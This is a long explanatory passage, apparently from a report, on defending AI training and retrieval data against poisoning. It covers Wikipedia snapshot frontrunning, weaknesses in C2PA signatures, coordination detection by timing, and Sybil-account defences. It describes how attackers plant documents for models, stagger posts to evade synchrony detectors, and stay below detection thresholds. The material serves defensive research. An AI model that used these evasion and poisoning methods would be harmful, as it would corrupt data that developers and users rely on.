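In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies recommended the same defence in *AI Data Security*. The agencies acknowledge that hashes can't protect a general web crawl this way, because no trusted person approved an original version to compare it with. They suggest trusting material that appears on many different websites, but a coordinated group tries to create that appearance. They also advise organisations that can't check the data themselves to avoid web-crawled datasets until better trust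 infrastructure exists.

The text in a published crawl is at least fixed from the day of capture. A chatbot that fetches live pages from a list of approved sites has the same weakness as the image datasets, since the text may have been added or changed after the site was approved.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues' second attack, frontrunning, exploited the predictable timing of Wikipedia snapshots. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site. A false edit that is live when the snapshot reaches the article stays in that snapshot even after editors remove it from the site.

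In 2022 the English Wikipedia took snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, working through the articles in a regular order. Researchers could usually predict when the snapshot would reach an article to within about 30 minutes. From 18 months of edit history, they estimated that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. They calculated from these two results that false edits could have reached the snapshot for 6.5% of articles. For other language editions, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits, and they say that bans and rate limits would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

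Wikipedia could snapshot its articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep a false edit live much longer. If editors find vandalism after 2.5 hours on average, spreading a random snapshot over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). This estimate assumes that the attacker doesn't use Sybil accounts to restore the edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. A day's delay would catch about 90% of the edits that editors eventually revert, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Neither method helps with falsehoods that nobody notices.

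Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots. Two years later, the NSA's guidance still described the snapshots as taken at known times and told developers to use only those that a trusted party had verified.

### What a valid signature proves

Hashes show whether a file has changed, but signed provenance is meant to show who made it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Its "content credentials" are blocks of signed metadata that accompany a file. They contain statements about the file, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash that ties the metadata to the file. The signer needs a certificate from an authority that C2PA recognises, and can add a time-stamp from an independent service.

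A valid credential shows that someone with a particular key signed the statements about a file, and that the protected parts haven't changed since. The time-stamp is evidence that the file existed by a certain time. C2PA (2025) states that credentials don't judge whether the statements are true. For example, Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025.

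Signatures also don't show whether sources are independent. One operator may control several keys, and fifty honest publishers with fifty keys may all have copied the same press release. Credentials can list a file's "ingredients", the earlier files that went into it. If publishers filled this in honestly, a program could trace many reports to one evidence root. But someone who wants copies to look independent will leave the list empty, so an empty list doesn't show that two items are unrelated.

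The system itself also has faults. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker can replace the time-stamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. An honest time-stamping service issues only the current time, so a replacement from one could make a file look newer but not older. Validators may also skip the check for revoked certificates. Adobe's tool kept accepting the Nikon signature after the revocation, while another tool rejected it. The researchers also changed the recorded location of a Google Pixel 10 Pro photo without invalidating its signature. Credentials can expire too. An unaltered image from an Arizona state pilot passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later.

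Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on content credentials for journalism or legal evidence yet. They report that version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns. One of them works at the NSA, whose 2025 guidance recommends content credentials for tracking where training data came from.

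So far, companies mostly use credentials to label what AI systems produce. *AI Identity* (2026) cites OpenAI, which adds them to DALL·E 3 images, and notes that EU and Californian laws encourage this by requiring machine-readable labels. *Sovereign Context Protocol* (2026) points out that C2PA's designers did not build it to track what AI systems consume.

Plain text is also difficult to sign because it has no obvious place for a signature. According to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 allows credentials in invisible characters, comment blocks or HTML tags. Text extraction would normally remove the HTML tags, and a filter that strips unusual characters would remove the invisible ones. Such a filter is useful because the Dark Sourcery fraudsters also hid odd characters in their phone numbers.

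Credentials are optional, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots and most upload systems remove them. A missing credential is therefore not a sign of manipulation. Nearly all legitimate web text is unsigned, so a developer who used only signed pages would have very little training data.

### Signing and fingerprinting whole datasets

A developer can also sign a dataset as a whole. The NSA recommends signing the data when it arrives, then having anyone who later changes it sign the new version. The log of changes should be append-only, so that nobody can quietly rewrite it. These measures protect against tampering inside the company or between supplier and customer. But if the crawl already contained planted documents when it arrived, the signature will cover them too.

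*Datasig*, a prototype that the security company Trail of Bits released in May 2025, makes a compact fingerprint of a dataset so that others can compare it without seeing the data. The program hashes every item, then applies a method called MinHash, which in effect puts the items in 400 random orders and records which item comes first in each. The share of these 400 records that match between two fingerprints estimates how much the datasets overlap, usually to within 5 percentage points. In a test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the program compared the full training set with half of it and estimated a 52.5% overlap, when the true figure was 50%.

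The fingerprint is accurate enough to show that two models probably learned from the same data, which helps a developer find other models at risk once somebody has identified a poisoned dataset. But it is too coarse to reveal a small attack. If an attacker adds 250 documents to a dataset of one million, each of the fingerprint's 400 positions has a 0.025% chance of changing, so the chance that at least one changes is about 10%. An ordinary hash of the whole dataset would almost certainly change, but it would also change if somebody corrected a typo.

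## Can the timing of documents and posts reveal coordination?

A defender with reliable arrival times can check whether several sources publish together more often than independent sources would. Most methods for this come from research on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, Facebook's term for groups working together to mislead people about who they are or what they are doing. Social media suit this research because the platform, not the user, records the time of each post. The methods can find accounts that repeatedly act within minutes of each other, but they do much worse when an operator spreads the same posts over a few hours. They are also hard to apply to crawled web pages, which rarely come with precise enough times.

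### From a log of actions to a group of accounts

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, described a method that many later studies follow. They assume that authentic users act somewhat independently, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination. The method builds a coordination network, which links accounts that behave alike even if they have never interacted. An investigator would:

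1. Choose a trace that the suspected operator would leave, such as shared links, reposts, posting times or changes of account name.
2. Drop accounts with very few actions, because two accounts that each posted once may coincide by luck.
3. Connect each account to the items it acted on, giving rare items more weight.
4. Link pairs of accounts according to how similar their weighted items are.
5. Keep only the strongest links, for example the top 0.5%.
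6. Extract the groups of accounts that are still connected, and inspect them by hand.

The weighting in step 3 matters because thousands of strangers may share a popular post. The usual weight is the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared the post. In a study of 11,669 accounts, this formula gives a weight of 0.85 to a post shared by 5,000 accounts and 7.8 to one shared by five.

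Pacheco and colleagues divided two years of tweets about cryptocurrencies into 30-minute intervals and linked accounts that kept posting in the same intervals. Some of the resulting groups were hyping coins, apparently so that somebody could sell at the inflated price. In one week of December 2017, the prices of three coins rose daily after large volumes of synchronised tweets about them. The method also picked up groups the researchers weren't looking for, such as coordinated spammers or advertisers who had nothing to do with cryptocurrencies.

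A search for bots would have missed many of the coordinated accounts. Pacheco and colleagues could compute bot scores in three of their five case studies, and in two of those three, most of the coordinated accounts looked human.

Honest people also leave these traces. A news site's share button produces identical posts from readers who don't know each other, and members of a social movement may agree to use a hashtag together. In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the method, without the timing trace, to 4.5 million tweets from the start of the war. They kept only the strongest 0.001% of links and found 11 groups with 541 accounts. They checked 191 of the posts that these groups had amplified most and found 12 misleading ones, concentrated in three groups. The other groups mainly engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. Treating all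 11 coordinated groups as deceptive would therefore have been wrong in most cases.

### How close in time is close enough?

Most studies count two actions as simultaneous if they fall within a set time window, and these windows have ranged from one second to a week. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a study of propaganda against the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organisation. That study linked accounts that retweeted a post within 10 seconds of its publication.

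In *It Takes a Village to Manipulate the Media*, Giglietto, Righetti and colleagues derived the time window for "near-simultaneous" sharing from political news links shared on Facebook before two Italian elections. They took the 10% of links with the shortest gap between the first and second share, measured how long each took to collect half of its shares, and used the median of those times as the threshold. They then kept only the pages, groups and profiles that had shared links near-simultaneously more than four times before the 2018 election, or more than three times before the 2019 one. This left 24 networks with 82 members in 2018, and 92 networks with 606 members in 2019.

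To test whether these networks spread bad information, the researchers used fact-checkers' lists of unreliable sites. In 2018, these sites published 39% of the news shared in a coordinated way and 5% of the rest. In 2019 the difference almost disappeared (4.9% against 4.5%), perhaps because Facebook had changed its policies or because new sites had replaced the listed ones. Still, 6.8% of the networks' members were on a separate list of problematic Facebook pages, compared with 0.3% of other pages. Giglietto and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds were unavoidably somewhat arbitrary.

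*Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) tested the same detector on 14 campaigns with known members, using seven time windows from 10 seconds to one day. The length of the window determined which kinds of coordination the detector could find. Short windows caught tightly synchronised accounts but missed slower ones, while long windows also linked people who had independently reposted something popular. Overlapping the windows, so that two actions just on either side of a boundary still counted together, made almost no difference.

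A detector can also work without a time window. In *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) gave a shared action exponentially less weight as the time between the two accounts' actions grew. They also analysed each type of action separately, so that an operator could not hide coordinated link sharing among many random likes.

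### Testing a pair of accounts against chance

Grouping methods return groups from almost any data, even if every account acted independently. Pacheco and colleagues suggested null models as a remedy but left them for future work. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) tested every pair of accounts against such models and calculated when a coordinated group can be detected at all.

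Their test starts with an item that both accounts acted on, such as a link. For each time one account shared the link, the program measures the time until the other account next shared it. It does this in both directions and averages the gaps. It then generates 100 random versions of the accounts' timing and counts how many have an average gap at least as short as the real one. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by 101. If the count is four, the p-value is 5/101, or about 0.05.

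One such coincidence is weak evidence, so the program uses Fisher's method, a standard formula, to combine the p-values for all the items a pair shares. Five shared links, each with a p-value of 0.05, give a combined p-value of about 0.0009.

The result depends on how the program generates the random versions. Iannucci and colleagues compared four methods, called null models, that all keep the record of which account acted on which item and change only the times.

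| Null model | Where the random times come from | What it treats as innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | Anywhere in the period when accounts performed that type of action | Almost nothing |
| Uniform-account | Anywhere between the account's own first and last actions | Being active in the same weeks |
| Account-activity | The same day, at an hour when the account usually posts on that weekday | Similar daily habits |
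| Item-virality | The times when all accounts acted on that item | Reacting to the same popular item |

Suppose two newspapers post the same agency report within five minutes of an earthquake. This looks highly suspicious under either uniform model but normal under the item-virality model, because many others were posting the report then too. But a real campaign that posted the report at that time would also look normal. No null model in the study allows for both daily habits and popular items.

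### How strong must the pattern be?

Iannucci and colleagues turn each pair's p-value into a score, −ln(p) − 1. The score has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for independent pairs. Its mean is higher for coordinated pairs, and they call this higher mean, μ, the signal strength.

The researchers model the p-values of coordinated pairs with a distribution whose median is 0.5 raised to the power 1 + μ, where μ is the signal strength. The median is 0.5 with no coordination (μ = 0), 0.25 when μ is 1, and 0.125 when μ is 2.

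The scores for all pairs fill a table with a row and a column for each of the n accounts. If k of them are coordinating, scores are higher in the k × k cells where their rows and columns meet, but the defender doesn't know which rows to look at. Statisticians call this the planted submatrix problem, and have worked out how much higher the scores must be for various tests to detect the coordination.

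The most thorough test, the scan, adds up the scores within every possible group of k accounts and checks whether the highest total is too high to be chance. Two much faster tests use the whole table. The sum test adds up all the scores, and the spectral test computes the table's largest eigenvalue, which grows when many rows share a pattern.

Here are the boundaries for 50 colluding accounts among 10,000:

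| Boundary | Formula for μ | n = 10,000, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No test is reliable below this | The smaller of √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)) and √2 × n/k² | 0.47 |
| The scan works above this | 2√(ln(n/k) / (k − 1)) | 0.66 |
| The spectral test works above this | √n / (k − 1) | 2.04 |
| The sum test works above this | √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1)) | 5.77 |

Below 0.47, no test can reliably detect coordination, because the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to at least 0.34 (guessing gives 1). Between 0.47 and 0.66, nobody has proved whether a reliable test exists.

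Above 0.66 the scan would succeed, but it would have to examine about 3 × 10¹³⁵ groups, too many for any computer. Detection becomes easy at 2.04, where the spectral test starts to work. Iannucci and colleagues call everything between 0.47 and 2.04 "hard". For groups smaller than √n, which is 100 here, "hard" means only that both fast tests fail, and some other fast test might succeed.

At 2.04, the median p-value of a coordinated pair is about 0.12, which wouldn't look suspicious on its own. The spectral test works because it combines 1,225 pairs that are all slightly too close in time. At 0.47, the median is 0.36, and 1,225 pairs are too few for the test to work.

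Larger groups are therefore easier to detect. With 200 colluders among the same 10,000 accounts, detection is impossible below a signal of 0.20, and a fast test works from 0.36. With ten colluders, neither fast test works below a signal of about 11. A pair that shares a single item can't score above 3.62, because the p-value from 100 random versions can't be lower than 1/101. Ten accounts that acted together only once would therefore escape both fast tests, however precisely they timed it. These tests could detect them only if they acted together repeatedly.

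The formulas are approximations for large n and assume a single group whose members all coordinate equally. They also treat the scores as independent, although the scores of two pairs that share an account are correlated. In theory, adding up evidence from several types of action lowers every boundary, but the gain on real campaigns was smaller than predicted.

### Results on 26 known campaigns

Iannucci and colleagues then applied the theory to 26 information operations whose member accounts are known. They separately analysed seven types of action, such as sharing a link, using a hashtag or reposting, which gave 199 combinations of operation and action type. For each combination, they used the known members to measure the signal strength, and tried to recover those members with a method based on the spectral test.

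They scored the recovered group by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 (no correct accounts) to 1 (a perfect match).

| Null model | Combinations in the easy zone | Median F1 | Significant dense structure found | Recovered group matched the campaign better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | 84% | 0.36 | 186 of 199 | 133 of 199 |
| Uniform-account | 81% | 0.40 | 192 of 199 | 146 of 199 |
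| Account-activity | 54% | 0.24 | 188 of 199 | 111 of 199 |
| Item-virality | 36% | 0.18 | 186 of 199 | 91 of 199 |

The item-virality model measured no signal in 100 of the 199 combinations, although the recovered group still matched the campaign better than chance in 40 of them. Where a null model measured a signal, the boundaries predicted success fairly well. The median F1 was at most 0.04 in the hard and impossible zones, and between 0.39 and 0.48 in the easy zone, depending on the null model. Even in the easy zone, the method typically found only 34% to 38% of a campaign's accounts. It did best on reposts of the same post, with a median F1 of 0.62 under the uniform-account model, compared with 0.39 for the best of 20 earlier methods. However, the researchers told it how many members to look for, which a real defender wouldn't know. The earlier methods' scores also relied on the correct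 answers, but in a different way, so the comparison is not exact.

The fourth column shows that the data contained a significantly dense group almost every time, whether or not that group was the campaign. Under the uniform-account model, all ten combinations in the impossible zone contained dense structure, but in none of them did the recovered group match the campaign better than chance. The groups the method returned were usually denser than the campaign itself. A tight cluster in a coordination network is therefore not enough to show that an analyst has found a campaign, even if a significance test supports it.

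Oddly, the crudest null models gave the best results, although they are so badly calibrated that they find signs of synchrony even among the ordinary accounts used for comparison. Iannucci and colleagues suspect a flaw in the data. The dataset's compilers collected at most 100 posts from each ordinary account, and only from dates when the campaign was active. As a result, a model that spreads an account's actions over its own active period assigns the same coincidence a much lower probability for a campaign account than for an ordinary one. The platforms may also have caught only campaigns that made little effort to hide. Either way, 0.40 is probably too optimistic for a careful operator.

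### Spreading the posts over six hours

The simplest way to defeat a timing test is to stagger the posts. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how well this works. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. They used a language model to write campaigns about invented organisations and rumours, and added these to their copy of the data without posting anything on Telegram. Because they had created the campaigns, they knew which channels a detector should find.

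A typical campaign had ten channels. Each published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and four posts that pushed the campaign's message. All ten channels posted the message within five minutes in synchronised campaigns and over six hours in staggered ones.

The researchers tested five detectors. The synchrony detector looked for channels that posted in the same two-minute intervals more often than their activity levels would predict. The second looked for the same link in different channels within an hour, and the third looked for the same text. The fourth compared the wording of posts up to six hours apart, and the fifth compared their meaning, using embeddings that work across English and Russian.

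The results are AUC (area under the curve) values, which give the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

| Campaign | Synchrony | Same link | Same text | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, within five minutes | 0.95 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
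| Copied text, over six hours | 0.42 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, within five minutes | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, over six hours | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, over six hours, with a shared link | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Half in Russian and half in English, over six hours | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Quiet: one paraphrased, vague claim a day, over six hours | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
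| Quiet: one vague claim a day in each channel's own style, over six hours | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

For campaigns with four message posts a day, staggering the posts reduced the synchrony detector's score from 0.95 to between 0.42 and 0.49, no better than guessing. Each of the other simple detectors also depended on one habit that the operator could drop. The link detector was perfect when posts shared a link and useless otherwise, and paraphrasing defeated the text detector.

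Comparing meaning worked against every campaign with four message posts a day, though a detector that does this is only arguably content-blind. It did poorly against quiet campaigns, where an AUC of 0.94 still left a typical campaign channel ranked below 6% of the ordinary ones, or about 12 of the 195, and those 12 filled the top of the list. On average, the ten most suspicious channels included only one from the paraphrased quiet campaign and 0.3 from the one written in each channel's own style. Lowering the threshold to catch more campaign channels also flagged many honest ones, and it flagged some political communities much more than others.

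The staggered posts in the experiment were at most about six hours apart, and the detector that compared meaning used a six-hour window, so its perfect scores don't show how well it would detect a campaign spread over weeks. The campaign channels were also new, whereas real operators may use old accounts.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also used a language model to simulate 100 of the channels. Every detector failed in this simulation, and even comparing meaning gave an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.61. The detectors failed mainly because the simulated honest channels all had similar text. Their median similarity score was about 40 times that of the real channels, so the campaign did not stand out. The same could happen on the real web if language models come to write much of its honest text.

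### What does staggering cost?

An operator who staggers shares on social media gives up some reach, because an early burst can lead a platform's ranking algorithm to show a post to more people. Giglietto and colleagues give this as a reason why accounts coordinate. Antonakaki and Ioannidis say that staggering has no downside for the operator, which is therefore not quite true on social media.

Delay hurts an operator targeting AI systems much less than one trying to make a topic trend. A document planted in March is as useful in a training corpus as one planted in May if both are in the crawl. Delay matters mainly for fresh news, where an attacker wants to fill a data void before honest reporters do. Guerra and colleagues' planted pages did best when they attached a false claim to a recent event, so delay does weaken some attacks. Even then, a six-hour delay may be acceptable if honest coverage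 takes days to appear.

Some evidence suggests that real operators change their timing. In *Attentional DoS*, Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied accounts on X that repeatedly undo and redo their repost of the same post. They focused on posts that at least three habitual repeaters had reposted, which were mostly targets of Chinese-language spam. Tight, minute-scale timing dominated 19.2% of new targets in April 2025, but only 3.1% to 4.8% from October. By then, the typical gap between reposts had also moved from 18.9 hours towards a 24-hour cycle. The researchers hypothesize that the same operators changed their schedule, but they did not follow individual accounts over time.

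Operators can also change what they share and where they put it. *Adapting to Mitigation Efforts* (Giglietto, Terenzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a Facebook network that began putting its links in the first comment under a post instead of in the post. It later mixed in links to respected newspapers. The first change would hide the links from a detector that checks only posts, and the second would make the network's list of sources look more normal. The researchers suggest the network may have been trying to get around Facebook's rules.

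Toya and colleagues got better results from accounts' reposting habits than from synchrony. They counted how many different posts each account had repeatedly reposted, then looked for posts where most of the repeat reposters had a count of at least 100. This identified 84,804 posts, 55.5% of which showed no synchrony on the scale of a minute. Staggering the reposts doesn't remove this signal, because the same accounts still appear together on one target after another. To avoid producing it, an operator would have to use new accounts for each target, which takes money or time on any platform that makes accounts hard to get.

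### From accounts to documents

To apply these methods to AI inputs, a defender has to decide what to treat as an account and what to treat as an item. The account could be a website or an uploader. The item could be anything two documents share that a program can extract, such as a link, a quoted source or a phone number. Pacheco and colleagues mention related work that found networks of websites posing as independent news sources by looking for similar text published within short periods. The approach can therefore work for web pages, at least when the sites publish often.

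Many planted documents come with far fewer timestamps than a social media account, which may leave thousands. A Sybil website that exists to host one page leaves only one. Pathak and Sharma's attack needed only ten documents to take every place in the model's prompt. If ten separate sites published those documents and never published anything else together, the defender would have a group of ten sites with a single shared item. By the formulas given earlier, neither fast test could pick that group out from 10,000 sites.

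The size of the web makes this worse. To detect 50 colluding sites, the spectral test needs a signal of 2.04 among 10,000 sites, but about 20 among a million. The theoretical limit rises only from 0.47 to 0.64. So a defender gains a lot from narrowing the search first, for example to sites that cover one subject or to the sources retrieved for one group of questions.

Crawl times are also only a rough guide to publication times. Suppose a crawler reaches each page at a random moment in the two weeks after publication. Two pages published in the same second would then have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being crawled within two minutes of each other. A change in the crawler's speed can also create a false burst, as happened with the English-language Pravda site. A defender who has only crawl times can look for patterns over months but not over minutes.

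A document store, forum or wiki that keeps its own log of uploads doesn't have this problem. If ten accounts each add a document about the same obscure product within five minutes, the operator can see it in the log. If they take a month, the operator has to rely on other evidence, such as whether the same ten accounts have appeared together before.

Even with perfect timestamps, bursts of honest activity can look coordinated. In the TeleTwin data, the real channels published 10,201 messages about the conflict on 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Iran and Israel, which was ten times the median for the summer. Speed alone isn't suspicious either, since about one in ten forwarded messages appeared within roughly two minutes of the original. News agencies, embargoed press releases and scheduled publishing also lead independent websites to publish at the same time.

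The item-virality null model is meant to avoid flagging such bursts by comparing two sources with everyone else who covered the story. This works for a war that hundreds of outlets report, but it fails in a data void, where the planted pages may be the only ones on the subject. If they are, the model draws its random times from the attacker's own schedule, so the real timing looks ordinary. Iannucci and colleagues found a similar problem in their data, where many items had been shared by exactly two accounts. If each account had acted once, the model always gave a p-value of 1, even if both had acted in the same second.

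For obscure subjects, a defender would do better with the account-activity model, which compares each source with its own past habits. The model can't test a site that has no publishing history.

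## Can links between accounts expose one operator behind many identities?

A timing test is of little use when a site has published only once. Links between accounts may be more useful to a defender, because an operator can create a hundred accounts in an afternoon but can't as easily persuade strangers to befriend them. Most research on this idea concerns social networks, where the shape of the network alone was a weak signal and the way real users respond to newcomers has worked much better.

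### Why a newcomer can't prove it is separate

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), considered a network in which no trusted authority certifies the participants. A newcomer can then show that it is distinct from the others only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving a hard puzzle while the others solve theirs. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

- An attacker with a thousand times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can present a thousand identities. If a cheap phone has to be able to solve the puzzle, a large computer can solve it many times over.
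- Everyone has to take the test at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can pass it under one name, then use the same machine to pass it under the next.
- Vouching doesn't help much. If a newcomer needs 100 members to vouch for it, an attacker who already has 100 accepted identities can vouch for as many more as they like.
- The members who vouch also have to run their tests at the same time. If they don't, even a weak attacker can show a different identity to each group of 100 members, which gives 100 identities in a network of 10,000.

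A system could escape these limits only if its participants had nearly equal resources, it tested all identities at the same time, and it required more participants to vouch for an identity than there are dishonest participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic at large scale.

The alternative is to rely on an authority, which may be informal. WhatsApp in effect relies on phone companies, since each account needs a number. The web has registries for domain names, but one customer can buy as many names as they can afford, so a new domain doesn't show that there is a new person behind it.

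### Short walks from an honest user

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) proposed using friendship as the scarce resource. An attacker can freely link fake accounts to one another, but a link to an honest user requires that user's consent. If few honest users agree, only a few links, called "attack edges", connect the honest accounts to the fake ones, however many fakes there are.

A random walk, which moves from each user to a randomly chosen friend, rarely crosses this bridge. With *n* honest users and *g* attack edges, a walk of *l* steps from a randomly chosen honest user reaches the fake accounts with a probability of at most *gl*/*n*. For a million honest users, 1,000 attack edges and 20 steps, that is at most 2%.

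SybilGuard uses a modified walk called a random route:

1. Each user makes a fixed random table that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one, so a route that arrives by a given link always leaves by the same partner.
2. Every account follows a long route through the network and registers its identity with the users along the way. These users allow only one identity per route.
3. An honest user accepts another account only if their two routes meet and the account has registered at the meeting point. The routes of two honest users nearly always meet if they are long enough.

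Because the tables are fixed, two routes that cross the same link in the same direction stay together from then on. All the fakes' routes that come through one attack edge therefore follow the same path through the honest accounts and differ only in how many steps they have left. This limits the number of distinct routes, and so the number of fakes that can register.

The limit for each attack edge grows in proportion to √*n* × log *n*. Two years later, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, in *SybilLimit*, replaced the long route with many short ones and reduced the growth to log *n*. The difference was large in a simulated network of a million honest users:

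| Number of attack edges | Fakes accepted per edge, SybilGuard | Fakes accepted per edge, SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 15,000 | About 2,000 | About 10 |
| About 15,000 to 100,000 | No limit | About 10 |

An attacker would need about 500 real friendships under SybilGuard, and nearly 100,000 under SybilLimit, for the fakes to outnumber the honest users. Yu and colleagues also proved that no method of this type can lower the limit below a constant number of fakes per real friendship, so these methods can restrict how many fakes get in but can't keep them all out.

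Both guarantees assume that the honest part of the network is "fast mixing", meaning that after a number of steps proportional to log *n*, a walk should be about equally likely to be on any link, wherever it started. SybilLimit tested this on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of computer science papers, and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough. This was encouraging because people form tight groups of friends, and a walk could easily get stuck in one.

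### Honest groups that look fake

Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) showed in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* that such groups are a serious problem. They compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two related schemes, and found that all four in effect rank accounts by how well they connect to a trusted user. In a test network of two communities with 256 members each, every scheme ranked the trusted user's own community first, but the schemes agreed about little else. An ordinary algorithm for finding communities detected fakes about as well as the specialised schemes.

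The schemes therefore can't distinguish a group of fakes from a group of honest people who have few friends in common with the trusted user. To measure this, the researchers rewired a network to gradually separate its two honest communities, without changing the number of accounts or links. Each time, they attached 256 fakes by 40 links. As the communities separated, the accuracy of all four schemes fell almost to chance.

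The same pattern appeared in eight real networks. The schemes tended to be less accurate in networks with stronger community structure (correlation −0.81).

An attacker who knows the network can do even better by befriending people close to the trusted user. When Viswanath and colleagues simulated this on a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, the schemes did worse than chance, ranking the fakes as more trustworthy than the honest students. Only the position of the attack edges had changed, not their number. The SybilLimit guarantee doesn't cover this case well, because it concerns how many fakes get in and offers little assurance for a network with strong communities.

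The researchers suggest giving the algorithm several trusted users, one in each community. This would help honest minorities, but someone has to find a trustworthy member of every group first. They also suggest limiting what extra accounts can do instead of trying to identify them. One of the four schemes, SumUp, already restricts how many votes can come from a poorly connected region.

### What the fakes on Renren did

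Another problem with the early schemes was that nobody had checked how fake accounts behave in practice. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) did this by studying about 660,000 fake accounts banned by Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users.

Most of the fake accounts had no fake friends (over 70% according to the paper's introduction, 80% according to a later section). Most of the others belonged to one group of 63,541 accounts, which had 134,941 links among its own members but 9.8 million to normal users, or about 155 per fake. A method that admits ten fakes for every link to a normal user would have admitted the whole group.

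Even the links between fake accounts were mostly accidental. Spammers' software looked for popular users to befriend, and some of the popular users it found were other fakes. These links appeared at random points in each account's life. An operator who was deliberately connecting the accounts would probably have added those links first, to make the accounts look established.

Yang and colleagues compared 1,000 fake accounts with 1,000 normal users and found that the fakes could be detected from how they made friends. Recipients accepted 79% of friend requests from normal users, who mainly asked people they knew, but only 26% of requests from fakes. Fakes also sent requests much faster, and a limit of 40 an hour would have caught about 70% of them without flagging any normal user in the sample. A fake's friends rarely knew each other, because software had picked them from all over the network.

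A simple rule that combined these three signals caught 98.7% of the fakes, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. At that rate, a single pass over 120 million normal users would wrongly flag 600,000 of them. Renren had already caught the fakes in the sample by other means, so the sample may be missing more careful ones. Still, Renren used an adaptive version of the detector from August 2010 and banned about 100,000 accounts with its help in six months.

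### Who receives the request, and who accepts it

Acceptance rates are a crude measure because some people accept everyone. *Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020) describes SybilEdge, a Facebook algorithm that considers who received each friend request. It is meant for new accounts, meaning those that are less than a week old or have sent fewer than 50 requests. These accounts have so few links that methods based on the shape of the network do badly on them.

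The algorithm uses two differences between people. They differ in who sends them requests, because fakes and real users tend to approach different targets. Among Facebook users, 65% were at least 1.5 times as likely to receive a request from one group as from the other. People also differ in how well they recognise fakes, and over a third of users were at least 1.5 times as likely to accept a request from one group as from the other.

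SybilEdge combines this evidence with Bayes' rule. Suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, and a new account sends requests to three people whom fakes choose twice as often as real users do. The odds that the account is fake rise from 5:95 to 40:95, which is a probability of about 30%. If all three people accept, and each is 1.5 times as likely to accept a fake as a real user, the probability rises to about 59%. The full algorithm also gives less weight to people about whom Facebook has little data.

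The Facebook detector achieved an AUC above 0.9 on accounts that had sent only a few friend requests (guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector 1). But it needs far more data than SybilGuard did. Facebook had reliable labels, real or fake, for most of its active users, and could learn from them how each person responds to requests from real and fake accounts. Few other platforms could do this.

The data makes one known form of evasion harder. An attacker can sacrifice some accounts to find out who accepts requests from strangers, then use the remaining accounts to approach only those people. This defeats a method that looks for accounts with few honest friends. But Breuer and colleagues' algorithm would probably learn that these people attract fakes, so a new account that approached only them would look suspicious. To avoid that, the attacker would have to approach more typical people, many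 of whom would refuse.

A platform without Facebook's labels could test users directly. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025), in *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests*, suggest sending some users requests from dummy accounts. If an honest user rejects them, the method treats everyone whose request that user did accept as honest too. If one of those people also rejects the dummy requests, the method can add everyone whose request that person accepted. To avoid sending fake requests to the whole network, the algorithm tests the users who are most likely both to resist and to reveal many new honest accounts.

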